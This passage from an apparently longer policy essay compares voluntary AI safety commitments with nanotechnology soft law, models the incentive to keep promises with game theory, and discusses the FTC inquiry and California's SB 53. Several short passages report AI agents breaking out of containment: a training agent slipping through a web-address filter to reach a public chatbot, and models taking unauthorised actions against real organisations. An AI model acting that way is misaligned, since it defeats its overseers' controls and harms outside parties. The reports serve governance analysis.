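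Some of the framework's contents became public anyway. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. Officials from across the administration would review a nearly finished model in a high-security environment, and the developer's own staff would have limited access to it during the review. The June order allows the government to classify the tests that determine which models qualify, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

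Smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement. A few had attended the White House meeting, according to Forlini, but Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. A developer that has not read the framework cannot tell whether its next model would qualify or how to prepare. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, so companies that release model weights worried that customers might prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". The omission could also help these companies by giving them fewer obstacles while they catch up, but they could not judge which effect was larger without seeing the rules.

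EPA had been much more open about how its programme would work. The NMSP's rules were always public, even though companies' data was often confidential. EPA released drafts of the main documents in July 2007, held a public meeting on them in August and took written comments before the launch, so critics could object to the design while it could still be changed.

### Reasons for secrecy

Of the reasons for withholding information, trade secrets are the one the two fields share most closely. Competitors may want to copy a nanomaterial's coating or a method of training a model. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. Trade secrecy is a good reason not to publish how a product is made, but a weaker reason to withhold a safety finding. The two kinds of information can be hard to separate, because other scientists can use a toxicity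 result only if they know which material it concerns. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a government that can keep it confidential. Companies did give EPA confidential information under the NMSP, though perhaps not their most sensitive.

Anthropic also argues that malicious actors could use some of its safety information. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon might serve as instructions. This is a strong reason for secrecy, but it applied much less to nanotechnology. A study showing that a nanotube damages rats' lungs would help a careful manufacturer far more than an attacker. Security was not the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment, however, and Forlini could not establish whether it was the White House's reason for withholding the framework. The government might reasonably hide its test questions, since a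 developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to definitions and thresholds, which developers need to know in order to comply.

The claim that disclosure would speed up rivals had no real counterpart in nanotechnology. A nanotube maker whose process leaked would have lost sales, but few would have thought the public less safe because a competitor could make nanotubes faster. In AI, some developers think faster progress is a danger. Anthropic's chief executive has called on companies to "pace the frontier", and withholding methods that would help others go faster is consistent with that. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on this ground, while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check.

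This reason is hard to test because commercial self-interest also favors redaction. White said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could also accelerate other developers. Nobody outside the company can tell which consideration decided a given redaction. Byrne wrote that the reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Redacting information that rivals could copy also tends to hide evidence when people most need it. If AI had barely helped Anthropic's research, a rival would have little to copy and the company would have little reason to redact. The more its methods speed up research, the stronger the case becomes for both outside scrutiny and secrecy. A confidential copy for Parliament, however, would help a rival only if somebody leaked it. Each new reader adds to that risk, but Anthropic accepted the same kind of risk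 with METR.

### Disclosing part of the evidence

An agency can publish totals without exposing any one company, as EPA did when it reported that 18 materials might be new chemicals. It could also require a sanitised copy with every confidential submission, which EPA left up to the companies. How much either method reveals depends on who decides what to leave out. Anthropic wrote the "not yet by a factor of 2" summary itself, and only readers of the private version could see how much doubt the summary omitted.

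An outside reviewer who has both the full and public versions of a report, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its models, can tell readers whether the differences matter. When Anthropic produced a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) included a section on the redactions for the public version. How much redactions matter has varied. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, commenting for METR, listed what METR had left out, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said the omissions did not affect the conclusions. In November 2026, METR could not assure readers of this.

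A reviewer can easily say whether its conclusions depend on hidden evidence. Judging whether the company was right to hide that evidence is harder, because the reviewer must also judge how much a rival could gain from it. METR did not attempt this for Anthropic's February report, and in November it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Asking the reviewer whether the public version gives a fair impression is more practical, and METR made that kind of judgement when it preferred "roughly two". But Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Researchers elsewhere cannot find mistakes in an analysis they have not seen, or apply its method to another developer.

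Incident reports to an agency avoid some of this difficulty, because a company can describe what its model did without revealing how it trained the model. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In Meta's case, according to Nolan, the testing firm Irregular had set up a test wrongly and given the model internet access. Irregular said this was the same type of error Anthropic had disclosed the week before. An agency that received such reports promptly could warn every developer about a recurring fault and publish the details later. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the House of Commons science committee asked what reporting requirements Britain had for such incidents and whether they were adequate.

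Voluntary incident reports would be as open to self-selection as the NMSP. A government can learn some of the same things without waiting for developers to report them by testing models itself. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But government testing requires developers to hand over their models, and in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

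## Why a company would keep a promise that no one can enforce

Anthropic could turn down the British institute because no law required it to hand over a model. Yet companies sometimes keep costly promises even when no law requires it. Some managers keep a promise because they believe in it. Others do so because customers, insurers or regulators would make breaking it more expensive. How expensive it has to be depends partly on what managers expect rivals to do.

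### A two-company example

Suppose two AI developers have each promised to hold back a new model until they finish a long round of safety tests. Each can keep the promise or quietly release the model early. The figures below are invented and show each developer's profit in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A 60, B 60 | A 10, B 80 |
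| A breaks its promise | A 80, B 10 | A 40, B 40 |

If B waits, A can earn 80 instead of 60 by releasing early and taking B's customers. If B releases early, A earns 10 by waiting but 40 by also releasing early. A therefore does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 60 each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

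A penalty for breaking the promise can change the outcome. The penalty can be lost contracts, which hurt as much as a fine. Its effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the loss from being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If A would lose contracts worth 100 over a breach, and there is a one in four chance that anyone finds out, the expected penalty is 25.

| Expected penalty | A's profit if B keeps its promise | A's profit if B breaks its promise | A's best choice |
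|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep 60, break 80 | Keep 10, break 40 | Break |
| 25 | Keep 60, break 55 | Keep 10, break 15 | Do the same as B |
| 35 | Keep 60, break 45 | Keep 10, break 5 | Keep |

With no penalty, a matching promise from B is worthless to A, because B would do better by breaking it. With a penalty of 25 for each company, B's promise has value because A will keep its own promise if it trusts B to do the same. With a penalty of 35, A keeps its promise even if it expects B to cheat. The penalty could rise from 25 to 35 just because outsiders became more likely to detect a breach, so audits can strengthen an incentive even if the auditor cannot fine anyone.

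Companies that face the same choice every year can also punish each other for breaking the promise. Suppose A and B each keep it only as long as the other does. If A breaks it, A gains 20 this year (80 instead of 60) but loses 20 in every later year (40 instead of 60). Even with no outside penalty, A should keep the promise if a dollar of profit next year is worth more than 50 cents to it today. This reason to keep the promise disappears if A can hide the breach. It also disappears if one early release would give A a lead that B could never close, because B could then no longer punish A.

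### Where the penalty or reward comes from

Reputation is the cheapest incentive to provide. A good name may help a company win customers, raise money and hire staff. Johnson and Bowman (2021) note in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI* that firms may follow voluntary technical standards to make international trade easier and to impress markets that value compliance. But reputation only works as an incentive if customers and investors notice a breach and keep caring about it. Abbott and colleagues argue that these groups are hard to organise, especially around a complicated new technology, and that their influence can shift suddenly when a new issue dominates the news. Concern for reputation could even discourage firms from joining the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program (NMSP), because some did not want anyone to think of their products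 as nanotechnology.

Regulators can offer favours in return for voluntary commitments. EPA's Sustainable Futures Initiative gave chemical makers a faster review if they agreed to screen new chemicals with methods the agency had approved. The European Union lets firms display an official logo if they accept environmental audits and publish their performance. None of the government programmes for nanotechnology that Abbott and colleagues surveyed offered anything similar. A faster review only benefits a company that would otherwise face a slow one, so this kind of favour depends on binding rules.

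A company may also keep a promise because breaking it could mean losing membership of a group. Responsible Care has some force because the American Chemistry Council requires it of members, and chemical firms want to belong for other reasons. The UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility programme with vague principles, lets companies in good standing use its logo and names those that fail to report on their progress. The White House has announced no comparable benefit that a signatory of the 2026 accord would lose by breaking it.

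When deciding whether a manufacturer is liable for an accident, a court may ask whether it took the precautions that careful firms take. A voluntary code can set an informal standard of care, even for firms that never joined it, so ignoring one can be expensive.

Insurers have to think about accidents before they happen. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, report that Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London all published studies of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2009, largely because they feared a repeat of the mass lawsuits over asbestos. An insurer can raise a company's premiums or refuse to cover it, and Tournas and Bowman expect insurers to use this power to shape AI as well. The nanotechnology record gives that expectation only modest support. In 2010 Lexington, an American insurer, launched a policy called NanoShield for makers of nanomaterials, but it appears to have dropped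 the policy since, and by 2021 there were no public reports of significant claims for harm to health. Insurers rely heavily on past claims to set prices, so they have little basis for charging a careless AI developer more than a careful one for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

Large buyers can impose conditions of their own. A government department could refuse to buy AI models from any developer that hasn't had an outside audit, and the developer would lose sales without a regulator or court getting involved. The chair of ISO's nanotechnology committee named procurement as one purpose of the committee's standards. However, a buyer has no such leverage over a company that doesn't need its business.

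The threat of binding rules if voluntary measures fail, known as the shadow of the state, has worked in other industries. For example, video game publishers created their own rating system to avoid government interference, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. But companies have to believe the threat. Abbott and colleagues argue that a government must be fairly certain about a risk before it can threaten convincingly, which is difficult with a new technology. They also argue that threats may damage the cooperation that makes soft law attractive.

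The threat of a new law is also weaker because the law would bind both A and B, whichever of them had provoked it. Each company therefore bears only part of the consequences of its own bad behaviour, and may rely on the other to behave well enough to keep regulators away.

In 2010 the political scientist Daniel Fiorino compared nanotechnology's voluntary initiatives with earlier environmental programmes. His report, *Voluntary Initiatives, Regulation, and Nanotechnology Oversight*, concludes that initiatives are more likely to be effective the less companies see them as "purely voluntary". Coglianese and Nash's *Motivating Without Mandates* describes voluntary programmes as attempts to entice firms with rewards instead of threatening them. The two views are compatible because one of the most valuable rewards a regulator can offer is relief from its own rules.

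### The NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon

Makers of carbon nanotubes had good reason to want such relief. EPA treated every carbon nanomaterial as a distinct chemical, so a company had to notify the agency about each new nanotube (Kosim, 2011, *EPA Approach to Regulating Carbon Nanomaterials*, a presentation by a member of EPA's staff). The agency usually responded with a consent order, a binding agreement that lets a company make a new chemical under certain conditions. Workers had to wear full-face respirators, and the company generally could not release any of the material into water. Most orders also required a test in which rats inhaled the material for 90 days. *EPA Issues Consent Order for Multiwalled Carbon Nanotubes* (Bergeson, 2008) describes one such order, which also required the nanotube maker to send EPA a one-gram sample.

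The rat test was a heavy burden for small and medium-sized firms. Companies had received estimates of $350,000 to $700,000 for it, according to New Haven Independent's *A Regulatory Sweet Spot?* EPA had offered to let companies provide the toxicity data jointly, and Technology Law Source's *An Industry Driven Approach to EHS Issues* (2010) explains that the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon formed to take up that offer. Twelve companies founded it on 15 March 2010, according to InterNano, a nanomanufacturing information site.

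In April 2011, ten companies in the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon sent EPA a draft agreement, *Terms of Proposed Testing Consent Agreement* (2011). It proposed that independent laboratories approved by EPA test representative samples of single-walled, double-walled and multi-walled nanotubes and thin flakes of graphene. The laboratories would expose rats to the materials for 90 days and might observe them for up to three months afterwards. The companies would report to EPA every 60 days and finish each test within two years of starting it, and the results would be announced to the public.

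In return, the companies wanted these tests to satisfy all of EPA's toxicity testing requirements for the carbon nanomaterials they already made. EPA would suspend the tests in their existing consent orders while the shared tests were under way, and would let them modify their products, within reasonable limits, without retesting.

The companies stood to save a lot of money by sharing the tests. The draft assigned eight of them to the test of single-walled nanotubes, five to multi-walled nanotubes, and three each to double-walled nanotubes and graphene. If the companies on each test split the cost equally, and all four tests cost the same, a company assigned only to single-walled nanotubes would pay between $44,000 and $88,000. Cheap Tubes, a company assigned to all four tests, would pay between about $347,000 and $694,000, roughly the cost of paying for one test by itself.

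The companies also asked EPA to make the agreement enforceable. Under their proposal, the agency could inspect the laboratories and audit the studies. A breach would count as a "prohibited act" under US chemicals law, with legal consequences for the companies responsible for that material. Enforcement was in the companies' interest because each one's savings depended on the others doing their share. EPA was also unlikely to give up its own testing requirements in exchange for a promise it could not enforce.

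John Monica, the consortium's lawyer, said that wanting to be good corporate citizens was a driving force. He gave Buckley (2011) a more practical explanation in *Consortium proposes consent agreement to test four types of nano carbon*: some members already had consent orders that required toxicity tests, others would need orders before they could sell commercially, and separate tests would be expensive and repetitive. Monica denied that several new rules EPA was then preparing had prompted the proposal, although the consortium's founding goals included giving EPA its views on future testing rules. If he was right, the consortium is better evidence that companies respond to existing rules than that they respond to the threat of new ones.

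The in-depth part of the NMSP had asked for similar work but offered no such relief, and only four companies joined. One of them, SouthWest NanoTechnologies, was also among the ten companies that signed the consortium's draft.

The consortium's incentives worked, but there was not yet evidence that it improved safety. Monica had sent the draft and was still waiting for EPA to start formal negotiations, which he expected to take several months. He expected the tests to take another two to three years. In 2012 Abbott and colleagues thought the consortium had strong potential but that it was too early to evaluate its success. Testing one representative sample could also miss a coating that made another company's product more harmful. EPA regarded each nanotube as a separate chemical because such small differences might matter.

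### What scholars carried over to AI

Scholars of soft law have tried to apply this experience to AI. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) uses case studies from environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences to examine what led organisations to put soft law into practice.

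*Soft law 2.0*, an essay from a research programme at Arizona State University, draws on experience with earlier technologies to propose that AI programmes include, from the start, both incentives to comply and mechanisms for implementing the programme and demonstrating compliance. One incentive is the wish to avoid inflexible laws. The essay also suggests making compliance a condition for something organisations want, such as insurance, a research grant or publication in a leading journal. Independent certification or public rankings can make reputation count for more. Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) later argued for an approach of the same name in a law journal article, also titled *Soft Law 2.0*.

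Such features were rare in the university's database of 634 AI programmes. Thirty per cent mentioned some means of enforcement or implementation, but that figure is generous because the researchers counted staff training, internal committees and budgets as well as third-party checks, and a company can train its staff in a code and then ignore it. Almost four in five programmes were statements of principles, recommendations or strategies. Only 16 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, and 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans. Tournas and Bowman found that none of the programmes involved insurance.

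The 2026 accord does better than most of these programmes because it provides for both internal and outside checks. In the two-company example, these checks would make a breach more likely to be discovered. But the expected penalty is still zero if a company faces no consequences when it is caught. *Soft law 2.0* calls for incentives as well as mechanisms, and the accord has few incentives apart from reputation.

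### OpenAI's restraint in 2026

OpenAI held back several times in 2026 even though no law required it to. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and in September it made a broader pause, which IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes. On 20 September, an AI agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system for other gaps.

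Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Later that month, the company announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

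Reputation probably helps explain this restraint, since another public breach so soon after Hugging Face would have been very damaging. OpenAI also had a more direct reason to stop in September. It admitted that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once the company knew this was false, continuing would have meant training its most capable models with containment that had already failed.

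These decisions were expensive, because idle computing power costs money and a shelved model earns nothing, but the delays were short. In the two-company example, a company that waits loses customers to its rival, whereas few customers will leave over an 11-day pause in training that they never notice. OpenAI's record shows that a leading developer will accept delays of a few weeks without legal compulsion, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would wait a year while a competitor pulled ahead.

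### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks deal with that possibility by making the promise conditional. OpenAI's 2025 framework made its promise depend on what rivals released, and Anthropic's depends on whether the company has a lead over its rivals.

Such clauses can be defended because they protect a careful developer from the worst result in the first table, where it earns 10 while its rival earns 80. A company with that protection may be willing to promise more. Two companies that each promise to hold back as long as the other does are also following the strategy that can make restraint rational over many years.

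Other companies can check whether a clause has been triggered if the trigger is a rival's release of a model, but not if it is Anthropic's belief about its own lead. Conditional promises are also fragile when there are more than two developers. DeepSeek has not signed the Seoul commitments, and if it released a dangerous model, that release could loosen the promises of companies that have signed.

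Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by openly agreeing to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

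The suit could discourage coordination even if it fails. With an expected penalty of 25, each company in the example keeps its promise only if it trusts the other to do the same, and executives can't build that trust if their lawyers tell them not to discuss a pause with competitors. The nanotube makers, also competitors, faced less legal risk because they proposed to share the cost of tests under EPA's supervision and did not agree to sell less. AI developers could probably share safety tests on similar terms more easily than they could agree on a joint pause.

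### When a public promise becomes a legal risk

Consumer protection law may give some voluntary promises legal force. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an inquiry begun that summer. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

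The FTC does not need a new AI law to act against a company that breaks a safety promise, because it already has power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and then skips the tests, the agency could argue that the statement deceived them, even if no law required the tests. Marchant described this possibility in 2019. Such a case would provide the kind of penalty the two-company example calls for, because it would punish the particular company that broke its word, while the threat of a new law applies to the whole industry.

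The companies have reason to take the inquiry seriously. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The inquiry had begun by the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so legal pressure may have contributed to that decision even though no law required it.

But this kind of enforcement could also weaken promises. A breach of an exact promise is much easier to prove than a breach of a vague one. A developer that says it "may utilize" certain thresholds, as xAI does, runs little risk, and one with no safety framework runs even less. Lawyers who expect the FTC to read a framework will probably want looser wording and more exceptions. The agency would also have to show that a broken promise mattered to customers, which would be easier for a promise about their private data than for one about halting the training of a model they had never used.

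## How voluntary terms became binding rules

The FTC can act against a broken promise only if a company has made one, but a legislature can require every company in a field to make the same promise. Supporters of soft law often argue that voluntary programmes prepare the way for such laws. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, for example, calls soft law a "living laboratory" that lets governments try out ideas such as algorithmic audits before they legislate.

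### What counts as a bridge

The bridge claim is that a voluntary programme supplies information, wording, methods or political agreement that a later binding rule uses. The information might be a list of the materials companies make, the wording a definition or a reporting form, and the method a test that laboratories have already tried. Political agreement might come from companies that stop opposing a duty because they already do what it requires.

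Timing alone does not support the claim that a voluntary programme's terms became binding rules. A health scare could prompt a government to launch a voluntary programme and, five years later, pass a law whose drafters never consulted the programme's records. The programme and the law could also share terms because both copied an older statute.

Officials' statements that they relied on the programme can show a real connection. So can a rule that reuses wording that first appeared in the programme, or that fixes a specific problem the programme exposed. The best evidence would show what the rule would have looked like without the programme, but that is rarely available.

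Pasqua's main example is weak by this standard. He traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019. The guidelines may well have influenced the Act's drafters, but the shared themes are little evidence of that, because almost every text on technology policy calls for transparency and accountability.

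### From the NMSP to EPA's 2017 rule

The path from voluntary terms to binding rules is easier to trace for the NMSP. In its interim report of January 2009, EPA named two parts of the Toxic Substances Control Act that it might use to fill the gaps in its data. Section 8(a) lets the agency require companies to report what they know, and EPA considered using it to get the missing information on production, uses and exposure. Section 4 lets the agency require new tests, which EPA considered because so few companies had joined the in-depth part of the programme.

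The agency took up the first option in April 2015. Its proposed rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2015), aimed to address data needs that the NMSP had identified, and repeated the agency's estimate that companies had reported only about 10 per cent of the materials on the market. The final rule of January 2017 was the first federal environmental regulation to require reports specifically on nanoscale materials, according to Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017).

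EPA's final rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), applies only to solid materials with particles of 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The material must also have a property that depends on its size, and that property must be a reason for making it at that size. Gold that a company makes at the nanoscale for its red or purple colour would qualify. The rule excludes materials with less than 1 per cent of such particles by weight.

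Next, the company works out how many reports it must file, because one chemical can exist in many forms. A different shape or coating always counts as a separate form. A different size counts only if the company changed its process to produce it and the difference is large enough. Both the average particle size and at least one of four other properties, such as surface area, must have shifted by more than seven standard deviations (a measure of how much measurements vary). For example, if a powder has 50 square metres of surface per gram, with a standard deviation of 5, the new powder would need about 85 to meet the threshold for surface area. The threshold is set this high so that ordinary variation between batches doesn't trigger a new report.

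Each report covers the material's identity, production volume, uses, manufacture, exposure and releases, and any existing health and safety data. Companies must report whatever they know or can reasonably find out, which may mean asking a supplier, but they do not have to run tests. They had a year after the rule took effect to report materials they had made in the three years before it. They must report a new form at least 135 days before making it or, if they decide to make it with less notice than that, within 30 days of deciding.

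Companies objected when EPA carried some of the NMSP's deliberate vagueness into a binding rule. The proposed rule exempted materials with only "trace amounts" of nanoscale particles. Commenters complained that this left too much to interpretation, so EPA replaced it with the 1 per cent limit. A joint letter, *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017), still asked EPA to keep the rule on hold until six months after the agency issued guidance. The rule took effect in August 2017.

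### How much the rule owed to the NMSP

The strongest evidence of a link between the voluntary programme and the binding rule is that EPA gave the NMSP's gaps as a reason for the rule. The agency also used the programme's data to decide which small firms to exempt. Its usual reporting rules exempted a company with sales below $40 million if it made no more than 100,000 pounds of a substance a year at any one site. EPA had by then reviewed over 200 nanoscale materials through the NMSP and its programme for new chemicals, and companies made at least 170 of them in volumes under 22,000 pounds. The usual exemption would therefore have excused many of the companies EPA wanted to hear from. EPA proposed to exempt only companies with sales below $4 million, and later raised the limit to $11 million.

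The origin of the reporting form is more ambiguous. In the proposed rule, EPA said that it had "slightly modified" the NMSP's form and would require the same information. But in its *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review* (2015) on the same proposal, the agency said it had based the form on its premanufacture notice, which companies already used to report new chemicals. Both accounts could be true if the NMSP's form was adapted from that notice. In that case, the programme would have tested and passed on wording from an older law.

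Other parts of the rule had sources outside the NMSP. The 1 per cent limit came from a workplace standard on labelling hazardous chemicals, and EPA chose the 135-day period after studying how far in advance companies filed notices for new chemicals. The legal authority for the rule, section 8(a), already existed when the programme began.

The 2017 rule excused companies from reporting again any information they had given to the NMSP, but they still had to supply whatever they had left out. Some commenters had wanted a full exemption for participants.

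EPA expected a binding rule to draw a much larger response than the NMSP had. It forecast 1,823 reports from 295 companies in the first three years, compared with 31 participants and 132 materials in the NMSP. This was only a forecast, and EPA's forecast for the NMSP had been far too high. The exemption for companies with sales below $11 million also probably excused many of the small firms that the NMSP had failed to reach. In 2020, when only new forms still needed reports, EPA expected each manufacturer to submit about one report every two years.

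The rule also did little about the lack of toxicity data. A company that had tested its nanotubes on rats now had to hand over the results, but one that had never tested them could comply by reporting that it had none. EPA made the basic part of the NMSP a legal duty and left out the in-depth part. The programme therefore did help lead to binding rules, and much of its contribution was evidence that voluntary reporting had not worked.

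### Other rules on nanomaterials

Three European measures have weaker links to voluntary schemes.

| Measure | What companies must do | Did a voluntary scheme feed it? |
|---|---|---|
| French register, from 2013 | Declare each year the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute, above a small minimum quantity | No clear sign |
| EU cosmetics rule, from 2013 | Notify the European Commission six months before selling most cosmetics that contain nanomaterials | No clear sign |
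| Amended annexes of REACH, the EU chemicals law, from 2020 | Describe and assess the nanoscale forms of a chemical when registering it | Possibly, through test methods |

The Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade group, has published a list of the voluntary schemes that preceded these rules, which includes Australia, Germany, Britain, Ireland, Denmark and the United States, but not France. The French register came out of the Grenelle laws, a broad package of environmental legislation from 2009 and 2010. French officials could have learned from the failure of Britain's scheme, which drew few responses, but it would take evidence from the drafters to establish that.

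The cosmetics rule was part of a general revision of EU cosmetics law in 2009. It built on companies' existing duty to assess the safety of their products, so its drafters had less need for a voluntary model.

For REACH, the most plausible source is the OECD's testing programme, in which countries and companies volunteered to sponsor safety tests on a representative set of nanomaterials. Regulators cannot sensibly demand a test that laboratories do not know how to run on nanoparticles, and the programme helped identify which existing methods needed changing. If so, the programme contributed test methods to REACH, though REACH also had its own technical projects on nanomaterials.

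Denmark ran a voluntary survey in 2007 and set up a mandatory register in 2014. The survey may have shaped the register, but the order of events is not enough to show that it did. Canada tried to go straight to mandatory reporting in 2009, but the trade association noted several years later that the scheme had still not materialized. Skipping the voluntary stage does not necessarily lead to a binding rule sooner.

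The Nano Risk Framework led to the 2011 ISO standard, which gave its method a wider audience and more authority. But ISO standards are also voluntary, and become binding only if a law or contract requires a company to follow them.

### California's SB 53

California made the clearest move from voluntary AI commitments to law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

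State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, made the same connection in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He said the bill codified developers' voluntary commitments, and linked to the Seoul commitments. He had a political reason to stress this, because a duty that companies have already accepted sounds moderate. But the bill's text supports him, since much of what it requires a framework to cover also appears in the Seoul commitments or in companies' own policies.

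SB 53 drew on an expert report as well as the voluntary commitments. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 adopts key elements of their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety measures and disclose enough for others to check them.

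The voluntary commitments probably also helped secure political agreement. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and a company that already publishes a framework loses little when its rivals have to publish one too. Compromise also played a part. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", and Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

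### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A start-up with revenue of $50 million that trains a model above the computing limit has to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, but does not need a safety framework. The clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so it does not apply to the start-up either. A company with revenue of $5 billion whose largest model falls below the computing limit is not a frontier developer. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,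 might pose catastrophic risks later. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

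For these purposes, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

### Incident reports and penalties

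Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
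- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would have to report it under the first category only if somebody was hurt. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes, or if the damage was enormous.

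An unusual provision of SB 53 could turn other voluntary terms into binding ones. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, but it violates California law if it makes that choice and doesn't comply. Federal guidance that no federal agency could enforce might therefore become enforceable in California.

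The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. In the earlier example of two AI developers, a company could gain $20 million by breaking its promise while its rival kept its own, so a single $1 million fine would not have changed its decision. But fines for several violations could add up, and a court case would damage the company's reputation.

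The law also makes breaches easier to discover. If employees who manage these risks tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation, developers must not punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

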